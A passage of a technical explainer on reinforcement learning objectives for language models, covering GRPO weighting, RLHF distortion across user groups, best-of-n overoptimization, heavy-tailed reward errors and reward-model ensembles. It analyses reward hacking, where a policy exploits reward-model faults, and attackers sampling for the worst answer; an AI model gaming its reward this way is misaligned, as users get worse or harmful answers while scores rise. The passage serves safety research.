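These results describe an ideal optimum, π*, which developers cannot compute directly because Z sums over every possible answer. Instead, they sample answers, score them and adjust the network's parameters to make the better ones more likely. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what these adjustments maximize without the KL penalty when a checker or crowd worker labels each answer right or wrong.

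Let p now be the current model's probability of success on a given prompt, and let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient ∇p is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise p fastest. Since p is the sum of the probabilities of all right answers, and ∇π = π∇log π for each of them,

∇p = E_π[R ∇log π(y)].

REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, samples answers y from the model and averages R∇log π(y) over them, where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y, and R is 1 if the answer succeeds and 0 otherwise. In expectation, this update equals ∇p, the gradient of the success probability, so training on many prompts maximizes the mean success probability across them.

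Rejection sampling throws away the wrong answers and averages ∇log π(y) over the right ones. Compared with averaging over all samples, this divides the update by the share of right answers, which is p on average. The update is roughly ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, draws a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged in a large group, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero when probabilities always add up to one. A right-or-wrong reward has variance p(1 − p), so the division gives

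∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so GRPO nearly maximizes the average of arcsin √p over prompts.

The three algorithms differ in how much weight they give to the same small improvement in p on different prompts:

| Success probability p | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 10 |
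| 0.9999 | 1 | 1.0001 | 100 |

Rejection sampling gives extra weight to prompts on which the model nearly always fails, but it weights prompts on which the model rarely fails almost exactly as a plain average does. GRPO gives extra weight to both kinds of prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conjectures that the extra weight on easy prompts contributes to a loss of diverse answers. That weight looks more attractive for safety training, where a prompt with a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer counts as easy.

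GRPO gets little of this benefit in practice, because groups are small. If the failure probability is 0.0001, a group of 16 answers contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. In the other 99.84% of groups, all rewards are equal, so subtracting the mean leaves zeros and the prompt has no effect on the model. When one answer in 16 fails, the mean reward is 15/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the failure gets a score of −√15, or about −3.9. With these numbers, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives an average weight of about 3.9, instead of the 100 in the table.

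Davis and Recht also show how to approximate other scalings. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation, for example, nearly maximizes the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and raises the ideal weight at p = 0.9999 to 10,000. With groups of 16, the same calculation gives only 16, because a steeper scaling gives each observed failure more weight but doesn't make failures appear more often.

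RLHF rewards usually have more than two levels. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats a reward between 0 and 1 as a series of right-or-wrong tests, one for each threshold that the reward might exceed. The mean reward is the area under the curve that plots the probability of exceeding each threshold. A policy that always scores 0.5 and one that scores 0 or 1 with equal chance both have an area of 0.5, although only the second ever gives an excellent or terrible answer. The paper's method averages the logarithms of these probabilities instead, which gives more weight to high thresholds that the policy rarely exceeds. Like rejection sampling, it adds almost nothing at the bottom of the scale, where a threshold that the policy exceeds 99.9% of the time gets a weight of 1.001, compared with 1 under the mean. Training that emphasizes the worst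 outcomes needs a different objective, such as CVaR.

### Does the choice of scaling matter?

Davis and Recht doubt that it does. For a single prompt, raising p also raises log p and arcsin √p, so all three algorithms have the same best solution. For many prompts, the best solution is still the same if the model can succeed on every prompt, since p = 1 everywhere maximizes all three averages. Davis and Recht compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to the one over the hinge and logistic losses, two standard ways of training classifiers that usually give similar results given enough data. They see no reason to prefer any scaling to plain p, but accept that the scaling can affect how training proceeds.

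The argument fails when the model cannot succeed everywhere and must trade success on some prompts for success on others. Suppose the network can become either Model A from the first section (failure probability 0.001 on every prompt) or Model B (0.1 on 1% of prompts, zero on the rest). REINFORCE's objective, the average success probability, is the same for both. The average of log p slightly favors A, whose shortfall from a perfect score is about 5% smaller. Under GRPO's ideal objective, 2 arcsin √p, A's shortfall is 0.063, ten times B's 0.0064, even though B fails a hundred times as often as A on its worst prompts. This happens because GRPO gives a large bonus for removing the last few failures on a prompt, and B has done so on 99% of them. With groups of 16, A's shortfall is only about 17% larger than B's.

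With a KL penalty, the argument fails even for a single prompt, because the best policy then does not succeed with certainty. Let p be the policy's probability of giving the right answer. If p is 1% under the reference model and the penalty's weight β is 1, maximizing p minus the penalty raises p to 2.7%, while maximizing log p minus the penalty raises it to about 28%.

The argument also assumes that training reaches the best solution. In one experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, small networks learned to navigate mazes. Networks trained with a close relative of REINFORCE on 128 attempts per maze did worse than networks trained on four attempts with a method that approximates log p, and GRPO with 128 attempts did worse than the same method with 16. Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that their method also learned mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods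 that maximize average reward failed. The scaling clearly matters in such cases, but these experiments are about finding rare successes, so they are not evidence that any of the methods removes rare failures.

### Whose average is it?

RLHF averages over people as well as over answers, because one reward model has to fit comparisons from users who want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether the resulting policy gives users a high average utility. In their model, each user assigns every answer a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers answer y to y′ with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y′))), where the sharpness s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations of users, of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility.

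Some distortion is unavoidable. Let s = 10, and suppose that 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The special answer then wins half of its comparisons with each other answer, and every other pair is also tied. If each user makes only one comparison, no amount of data can reveal which answer is special, although its average utility is five times as high (0.048 against 0.0095). The cause is the flattening of the sigmoid function. A utility difference of 0.01 moves the probability of winning by 2.5 percentage points, while a difference of 1, a hundred times larger, moves it by only 50 points. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

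(s/2)(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 1.08 for s = 1 and 5 for s = 10.

RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, it chooses the answer with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 25 for s = 10. With a constraint, distortion can grow exponentially in s. For example, suppose s = 10 and users compare a popular answer, a passable one and a niche one. One user in 4,000 values the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values the popular answer at 1, the passable one at 0.1 and the niche one at 0. If nearly all comparisons involve the popular answer, the niche answer gets a higher reward than the passable one, because its few enthusiasts make it beat the popular answer about 30 times in 100,000, while the passable answer does so about 25 times. If the reference model also almost never gives the popular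 answer, the KL constraint keeps that answer rare, and RLHF chooses the niche answer over the passable one. Average utility is then 0.00025 instead of 0.1, which is 400 times lower.

How much this matters for RLHF in practice depends on where the comparisons come from. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the reference model gives. In the example, the popular answer dominates the comparisons, but the model rarely gives it. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two distributions. If developers clip the rewards to a limited range, distortion in a representative case is of order sB, apart from logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open,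 distortion is of order s, the best possible up to a constant. These results suggest that RLHF is reasonable when developers collect comparisons on their own reference model's answers, and riskier when they reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by dropping the single reward. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons on average. In the example, users prefer the passable answer to the niche one in 73% of direct comparisons, so Nash learning would choose the passable answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit, whichever answers people compare.

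A group can be badly served even when the average over the whole population is good. Brodkey and colleagues extend the Nash learning guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, provided the developer names the groups in advance. On the coffee ratings, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both are far from the extreme ratios of the constructed examples, though choosing among four coffees is a much simpler task than aligning a language model.

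### Protecting the worst-served group

Max-min RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues tried on film reviews, gives every user the same policy and maximizes

min over groups g of E_π[r_g(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_g is the reward for group g. Developers usually don't know which annotator belongs to which group, so the method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

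Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward leaves a gap between what a group gets and what it could get. Their lower bound on this gap rises as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the data shrinks. In an experiment with two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly when the groups were equally large. When the other group was ten times larger, it predicted only 42% correctly, worse than guessing.

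The policies showed a similar pattern. After training on a single reward from the 10:1 data, a model beat its untrained version in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With max-min training, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. The evaluation used 50 prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, so differences of a few points mean little, but the minority did better under max-min training on all three of the paper's datasets.

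Max-min RLHF is closer to maximizing an average than its name suggests. *MPO* (2025) explains that it generalizes methods that maximize a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, because it amounts to maximizing that sum under the weights that make the best achievable result as low as possible. For those weights, the solution is again a tilted reference model, with the weighted sum in place of the reward.

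This can train a model to almost never give a compromise answer. Suppose two groups each have a favourite answer, worth 4 to them and 0 to the other group, and a compromise answer is worth 1.5 to both. By symmetry the groups get equal weights, so the combined reward is 2 for each favourite and 1.5 for the compromise. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and β = 0.1, the trained model gives each favourite about 49.8% of the time and the compromise 0.3%. Each group then gets an average reward of about 2, more than the compromise would give it, but about half of the answers it receives are worth nothing to it. If a score of 0 meant that the answer harmed the user, only the compromise would be safe for everyone, and the model would give it about once in 300 draws.

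## When does picking the best of n answers backfire?

Best-of-n selection can raise the reward of a reference model's answers without any training. But with some reward models, the true quality of the chosen answer rises at first and then falls as n grows, even while its proxy reward keeps climbing. Researchers call this *overoptimization*. It happens because reward models make mistakes; if the proxy reward were perfectly accurate, more draws could only help. Whether it happens with a given reward model depends on the model's errors on its highest-scoring answers. Those errors barely affect the averages developers usually use to judge reward models.

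### Which answer wins

Let u be an answer's percentile, written as a fraction: the probability that a random answer from the reference model scores lower. If ties are rare enough to ignore, an answer wins when the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so best-of-n gives the answer y with probability

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) × n u^(n−1).

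With n = 16, an answer at the top becomes 16 times as likely as under the reference model, one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and one at the median about 1/2,000 as likely.

The formula needs a correction for answers that are likely to come up more than once. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns an answer y as F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that a random answer scores at most as high as y, and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If y is the top-scoring answer and the reference model produces it 1% of the time, F is 1 and G is 0.99, so best-of-16 returns it 15% of the time and best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time.

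Picking the best of n answers can make any given answer at most n times as likely as before. Ideal RLHF has no such cap: in the earlier example with β = 1, it raised an answer's probability from 1% to 99.6%, and a high enough reward would raise a one-in-a-million answer to the same level.

To find the KL divergence from the reference model, we average the logarithm of the ratio n u^(n−1) over the winning answers. That gives log n + (n − 1)E[log u], and the average of log u over winners is −1/n, so the divergence is

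log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16 and 3.62 at n = 100. Researchers long treated this as the exact value for language models, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong, best-of-n returns the right one with probability 1 − 1/2^n. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every single answer is so improbable that the n draws hardly ever include the same one twice.

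The best-of-n distribution is the ideal RLHF policy for the reward log u with β = 1/(n − 1), because u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log u). For n = 16, β is 0.067. Replacing the original reward with log u keeps the answers in the same order but discards the distances between their scores, so an answer that beats its nearest rival by 1,000 points gains no more than one that barely wins. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves this equivalence and shows that best-of-n has essentially the highest possible *win rate* for its KL divergence. The win rate is the probability that the policy's answer beats a single answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. Measured by the proxy reward, the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1), which is 94% for n = 16.

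Picking the best of n answers backfires when harmful answers get high scores, because selection can make them up to n times as common. Selection is very good at removing bad answers that the reward model gives low scores. An answer from the lowest-scoring 1% wins only if all n draws come from that 1%, so best-of-2 cuts the probability of such an answer from 1% to 0.01%.

### Why the winner's score is too high

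Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and the reward model's error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 answers has an average proxy reward of about 2.51 × √2, or 3.5. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The chosen answer's true quality is therefore about 1.8 on average, and the rest of its score is error.

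The reward model in this example is unbiased over all answers, but it overrates the winners by 1.8 points because an error in an answer's favor helps it win. A developer who trusts the score expects twice the improvement that users get. True quality still rises with n, reaching about 2.7 at n = 10,000. If the errors are three times as large, the best of 100 has a true quality of only 0.8, which is still better than a random answer's 0. Normal errors like these reduce the benefit of selection but don't make it backfire.

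Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 also triggers a fault in the reward model, which adds a bonus unrelated to quality. The bonuses range from hundreds of points to millions. If any of the n answers triggers the fault, the answer with the largest bonus wins, and its quality averages practically 0, the same as a random answer's.

| n | Chance of at least one fault | True quality without faults | True quality with faults |
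|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks between 100 and 200 draws and then falls back to its starting level. A developer who tested only up to n = 100 would see steady improvement.

Errors like these are *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the general case where errors are independent of quality and quality has an upper limit. A very high score can come from a very good answer or from a very large error. With standard normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so a high score is strong evidence of quality, and the winner's quality approaches the maximum as n grows. With a heavy tail, an error of 101 can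 be almost as likely as an error of 100, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the winner's average quality returns to that of a random answer. Laplace errors, whose probability falls by the same factor with every extra point, lie at the boundary between these cases, and the winner's quality rises to a plateau below the maximum.

### Heavy tails in RLHF

The KL penalty in RLHF does not solve this problem. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

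Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t² for large t. The reference model then gives an answer that scores above a million once in a trillion draws. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 draws, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. If the high scores are errors, users get practically no improvement. If the answers are also dangerous, the policy has made them ten million times as common, with almost no visible change on a plot of KL divergence.

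Kwa and colleagues point out that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may well find others. The problem also can't arise if the reward is bounded. They prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. However, they think real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

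Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n for a broad family of heavy tails. They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe failure that KL-regularized RLHF can suffer. That is true of the proxy reward, which cannot explode at a small n, but true quality can still fall back to the level of a random answer even if the proxy reward rises slowly. For RLHF, they propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily.

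### Errors that depend on the answer

Even normally distributed scoring errors can make selection backfire if they are larger for worse answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study questions with right and wrong answers in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring answer is right. At n = 2, selection helps if a right answer outscores a wrong one in more than half of comparisons. At large n, the highest score comes from whichever group, right or wrong, has the wider spread of scores.

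Suppose half of the answers are right, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the best answer in each group lies z standard deviations above its group's average, the top scores are 1 + z and 1.5z, which are equal at z = 2. The largest of about 27 normal draws lies two standard deviations above the average, so the top wrong answer scores as high as the top right answer at roughly n = 54. At that point, picking the highest score is about as good as picking at random. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the top scores are equal at z = 4, which takes tens of thousands of draws.

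Yano and colleagues give the crossover as

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. For the two examples this gives 7 and about 3,000. Both are too low, because the formula uses √(2 log n) for z, which overestimates the largest of a moderate number of draws. It is more useful for showing how sensitive the crossover is to the spread.

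Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated reward models that make larger errors on worse answers. In the most extreme case, selection ended up worse than a random choice. In one of the simulations where selection failed, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 83%, so a developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on typical pairs could easily have chosen it.

### How often does it happen?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented overoptimization systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, and as Hahami and colleagues recount, the gap between its scores and the proxy's grew as training went on. True performance declined once the KL divergence grew too large. For best-of-n, they measured that divergence with log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues later showed is an upper bound.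 These experiments established that true performance regularly rises and then falls, but the curve doesn't show whether heavy tails, uneven errors or something else caused the decline.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails directly. They used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama-7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. The result for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores using an optimization method, but those sequences were so improbable that a policy using the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the reward model's errors are also light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open-source reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar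 prompts, and they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially for their own experiments.

To measure the effect of selection itself, Gui, Shao and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none produced a statistically supported decline in accuracy as n grew. When one model, Tulu, was given only the answers to MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. On public data covering several kinds of task, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

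Such tests provide little evidence about larger values of n. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores, so a fault that affects one answer in a million will almost never appear in a pool of 256. In one of the simulations, the errors had a tail heavy enough that quality must eventually fall back to that of a random answer, yet quality was still rising at n = 512. The evidence so far suggests that moderate selection with a decent reward model usually helps, but it cannot show that a much larger search would be safe.

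### Average quality or win rate?

Two theoretical papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the average true reward of best-of-n with that of a better policy, π*. The result depends on ε², the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's answers, and on *coverage*, C. C is the ratio of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the answers of π*. Despite the name, a high C means that the reference model rarely gives the answers that π* gives.

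Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

C/n + √(nε²).

The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second limits the damage from errors. The average error size among winners equals the average of w × |error| over reference answers, where w is the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most √(E[w²]) × ε. E[w²] is at most n because w never exceeds n and averages 1.

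Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the reward model makes no other errors. Then ε² is only 0.0001. Best-of-100 returns the worthless answer 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

Even with the ideal n, the guaranteed shortfall is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), whereas the best possible method achieves √(Cε²). For ε = 0.001 and a small constant C, these are about 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues reach the better rate by weighting each answer in proportion to max(0, r̂ − λ), where r̂ is the proxy reward and λ is a threshold. Above λ, the weights grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so a single mistaken score has less influence, and the guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

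Huang and colleagues tested both methods with the language model Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, best-of-8,192 with a small reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while the new method raised it by 0.9%, a change within the margin of error. With the largest reward model tested, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because its main setting was tuned while n was left fixed. Many of the differences were also not statistically significant.

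In March 2026, Sriraman and Block proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They changed the criteria for both the policy and the reward model, judging a policy by its win rate under the true reward and a reward model by how often it puts two typical answers in the wrong order. In the examples where Huang and colleagues find that best-of-n performs poorly, a few rare answers have a much higher true reward than the rest. Missing those answers greatly lowers the average reward but barely lowers the win rate, since a moderately good answer already beats most others. When answers are simply right or wrong, win rate and average reward are effectively the same, and both papers find a well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal.

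Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural criterion because people compare answers and never give them a numerical reward. But win rate has a serious drawback for safety, because it counts a disastrous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly dull one. A policy that gives a superb answer 95% of the time and a disastrous one 5% of the time has a win rate of about 95%. A policy that always gives an answer at the 90th percentile has a win rate of only 90%, but most people would prefer it wherever a disaster matters. Average reward would at least reflect how bad the disastrous answers are, if the reward scale includes that.

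Best-of-n can still backfire under the win-rate criterion if n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and choosing at random among the top N/M. However large N is, this makes no answer more than M times as likely as it is in a single draw. In the example of the worthless answer with the top score, choosing at random among the top 100 of 10,000 answers returns it about 1% of the time, compared with 63% when picking the best of the 10,000.

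A developer who prefers ordinary best-of-n has to find a safe n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the n beyond which more answers make the result worse. Gui, Shao and colleagues estimate a cap on n from half of a set of answers whose quality is known, then check it on the other half. Yano and colleagues do without such labels. They fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the higher one belongs to the right answers. That assumption would fail if a common kind of wrong answer got high scores, which is when a cap is most needed.

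### Right on average, wrong where it matters

Developers train a reward model to have a low average error on a set of data. An optimizer then looks for the answers with the highest scores, whether or not the data covers them. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every policy that is optimal under a reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data has regret below a chosen limit L. Regret here runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

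One of their results is that if the data give every possible action some probability, a small enough ε makes the data safe. But the ε that guarantees safety is proportional to the probability of the rarest action in the data. If some answer appears once in a billion examples, the average error has to be about one in a billion or less, which no developer could achieve or verify.

If the limit ε on the reward model's average error is fixed in advance, the data are unsafe whenever some bad policy's actions have a total probability below ε in the data. A reward model can score those actions far too highly and everything else correctly. Its average error then stays within the limit, but the bad policy is optimal under it. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the limit applies to the average. In some cases no data distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 1% and there are more than 100 bad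 policies that have no actions in common. The probabilities of all their actions add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy's actions must have a total probability below 1%.

A chatbot could meet this condition because it can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as different languages. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Even if the data penalizes the answer in a hundred styles, it can leave out others.

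They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability and that, for every prompt, at least one bad answer is sufficiently unlikely. The penalty fails to prevent the problem because a rare answer's reward can be very wrong without affecting many comparisons. If a harmful answer has a reference probability of one in a million, it appears in only about two of every million pairs of answers. A reward model could overrate it by 20 points and still predict almost all comparisons correctly. If β = 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0, the optimal RLHF policy would give the harmful answer 99.8% of the time. Best-of-100 would give it 0.01% of the time, since picking the best of 100 answers can multiply its probability by at most 100.

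The theorem concerns the worst case, so a single bad reward model is enough to make a data distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks usually do better than the worst case. Fluri and colleagues therefore call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes settings, and leave open how many real failures these results explain. But the theorem does show that, contrary to a common inference, a low test error alone cannot guarantee that a policy optimized against a reward model is safe.

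### Pessimism and shared errors

Pessimism means lowering an answer's score when its reward is uncertain. Developers usually do this with the reward-model ensembles from the first section, by penalizing answers whose scores vary across the models.

Averaging several reward models works well when their errors are independent and moderate. In the normal example, the average of five models has a fifth of the error variance of one model, and the true quality of the answer picked from 100 rises from 1.8 to 2.3, close to the 2.5 that a perfect reward would give. But if half of the error variance is common to all the models, quality reaches only about 2.0, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.05.

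Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores protects against rare, enormous errors better than taking the mean. Suppose each of two reward models has a fault that inflates its score for one answer in 1,000, and the faults are independent. The mean is inflated whenever either model fails, which happens for about two answers in 1,000. The minimum is inflated only if both models fail on the same answer, which happens for one in a million. But when the minimum is used, a single mistaken low score can rule out a good answer. If each of five models independently gives good answers a low score 5% of the time, taking the minimum rejects 23% of them.

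The pessimistic score that Hahami and colleagues derived in June 2026 offers a compromise. They imagine an adversary who chooses the probabilities of the possible rewards so as to make the average reward as low as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence from the probabilities that the developer believes. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β), up to normalization, and the resulting score is the tilted average from the first section,

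−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For the suspect answer in that section, which eight of ten reward models scored at 5 and two at −5, this gives 2.92 at β = 100, 2.05 at β = 10, 0.88 at β = 5 and −3.39 at β = 1. The plainer answer scores 2 at every β, so it ranks above the suspect one once β falls slightly below 10.

If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues recommend this simpler version for small ensembles, because a few models give too little information about the shape of the tail. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of 71% for five models. When the models' scores fall into two clusters, the normal version can be far too severe. In the example with β = 1, it gives −5.9, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

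Pessimism also takes more computation, since five reward models have to score each of the n answers. Other methods take less because they estimate the uncertainty from a single network. All of these methods depend on calibration, meaning the estimated uncertainty has to be large where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives no such estimate, and it uses only which answer the annotator preferred, not how confident they were.

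None of these methods can correct an error that all the reward models share. If all ten models give a harmful answer a score of 5, the mean, the minimum, and the pessimistic score for every β are also 5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as the ensemble grows, its policy converges to the one that is optimal for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

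Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled answers. The ensembles worked better when their members differed in the random seed for pretraining and not just in the seed for fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in both settings because every member made similar mistakes. If reward models learn from the same comparisons, and those comparisons leave out a harmful style of answer, all the models may overrate it by about the same amount, which leaves little disagreement to penalize.

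## What happens when training assumes one answer and use takes the best or worst of many?

After training a model with RLHF, a developer may sample n answers and keep the best (best-of-n), and an attacker may sample n answers looking for the worst (worst-of-n). Ordinary RLHF optimizes for neither, because it scores each answer on its own. Balashankar and colleagues argue that such training is suboptimal when answers are filtered afterwards.

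To see why, we can describe each answer by its percentile among the reference model's answers. Suppose a steady model always answers at the 60th percentile, while an erratic one answers at the 95th percentile half the time and at the 10th the other half. The table shows how often each model's selected answer beats the reference model's when both models draw the same number of answers and we select one from each set in the same way.

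| Model | One answer | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | 13% | 97% |
| Erratic | 52.5% | 76% | 38% |

The steady model is better for a user who sees one answer, and much better against an attacker with four tries. With a good selector, though, it usually loses, because the best of four reference answers tends to lie above the 60th percentile. The chance that all n reference answers fall below percentile u is u^n, so the best of them has an average percentile of n/(n + 1). By symmetry, the worst has an average of 1/(n + 1). For n = 4 these are 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a single answer.

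### Percentiles, a transformation and ordinary RLHF

InfAlign, a method from Balashankar and colleagues, maximizes the win rate after selection, minus the usual KL penalty. The penalty still applies to the model's answers before selection, because people will also use the model in other ways.

Ordinary RLHF can reach the optimum of this new objective if the developer changes the reward. For any target policy π*, the reward β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) makes π* the ideal RLHF policy, by the derivation for RLHF. A suitable reward therefore exists, but the developer can't compute it this way without knowing π*, so InfAlign approximates it in three steps.

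The first step converts rewards to percentiles. For each training prompt, the developer draws 100 answers from the reference model, then replaces each answer's reward with the share of those 100 that score lower, counting ties as half. The reference model's scores are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever scale the reward model uses. The developer can therefore use a toy model to choose the next step, because the win rate and the KL divergence no longer depend on the reward model or reference model.

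The developer then transforms the percentile u into a new reward, which is exp(tu) with a positive t for best-of-n and −exp(tu) with a negative t for worst-of-n. With t = 10, moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top adds about 13,900 points, while moving one from the bottom to the median adds 147. With t = −10, moving an answer from the bottom to the 10th percentile adds 0.63 points, while moving one from the median to the top adds 0.007. Finally, the developer runs ordinary RLHF with the transformed reward.

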